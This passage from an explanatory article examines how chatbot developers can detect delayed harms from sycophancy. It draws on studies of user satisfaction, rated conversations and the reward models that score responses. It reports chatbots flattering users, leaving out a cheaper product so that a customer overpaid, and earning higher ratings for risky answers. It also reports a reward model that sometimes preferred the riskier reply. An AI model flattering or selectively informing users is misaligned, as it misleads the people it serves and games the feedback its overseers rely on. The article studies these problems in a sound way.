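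Raters also need to see enough of the outcome. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. In training, raters learned only about the product the customer bought, so they would have seen that the dishwasher was suitable but not that the customer had overpaid by $180.

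A simulation that ends too early has a similar problem. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping early shrinks as the simulation gets longer, but it can shrink slowly. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, a 30-day simulation leaves out 74% of the total weight of the future, and a one-year simulation leaves out about 3%.

### What happens to users later

Researchers can measure delayed effects on users by following the same people for several weeks. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day about personal matters such as relationships and careers.

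After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better and were more inclined to follow the advice than people in the other groups. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

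The difference is small, the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory in advance, and the participants didn't spend less time with other people. Still, a developer choosing between the two chatbots by session ratings would have picked the one with the worse later result. Many users would make the same choice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to.

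Studying rarer and more serious harm requires far more data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, work at Anthropic.

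In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these problems got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Replacing users with an automatic judge may not solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores responses for training. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

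They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. But some users sent personal messages that the chatbot had written for them, then came back and said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users who regretted a message but never told the chatbot would be missing from the data, like the grocer's customers who fall ill and don't complain.

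Not all validation is harmful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some worried that constant agreement could isolate people by making them feel justified in cutting off relationships. Others valued the validation as emotional support, including during severe depression. A developer that penalized every supportive answer might therefore harm some of the users it wanted to protect.

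### Why developers still use early signals

A developer that waited six months for the results of each update before testing the next could test only two a year, and users would have to live with known faults in the meantime. Immediate ratings are also informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users can often tell straight away that an answer is irrelevant or that code doesn't run.

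Experience at other online companies suggests that early results usually show correctly whether a change is good or bad. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that a change seldom looks good at first and turns out badly later, or the reverse. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) evaluated predictions based on early data from 200 tests at Netflix. The decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, and the paper concludes that being able to run more tests is probably worth the loss in reliability.

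The workshop also identified exceptions, including changes to content quality. When Facebook removed some of its safeguards against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube made sensational videos less prominent, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered by three months. Flattery is probably another exception, since it also makes a product more appealing at first without making it more useful.

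But these companies mainly wanted to predict usage and revenue, and a harmful chatbot may do well on both. By the end of the three-week experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. A developer that measured success by how often people came back could therefore reward the behaviour that made them less satisfied with their social lives. OpenAI's plan to focus on long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness, because users may stay satisfied with a chatbot that keeps confirming a false belief.

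Early side effects and animal tests can mislead drug researchers too, but a trial follows its patients and can correct the mistake. A robot's safety critic can also learn from later falls. Chatbot developers would have to collect later outcomes deliberately. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an early signal without some long-term experiments. A developer could rely on early signals for most decisions and ask a random sample of users some weeks later what they did with the advice and how it turned out.

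For common harms, the sample can be fairly small. In the example where flattery raised regret from 16% to 22%, following up about 670 users of each version would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Rare harms require much larger samples. By the rule of three, showing that a severe harm affects fewer than one user in 100,000 would require following up about 300,000 users and finding no cases.
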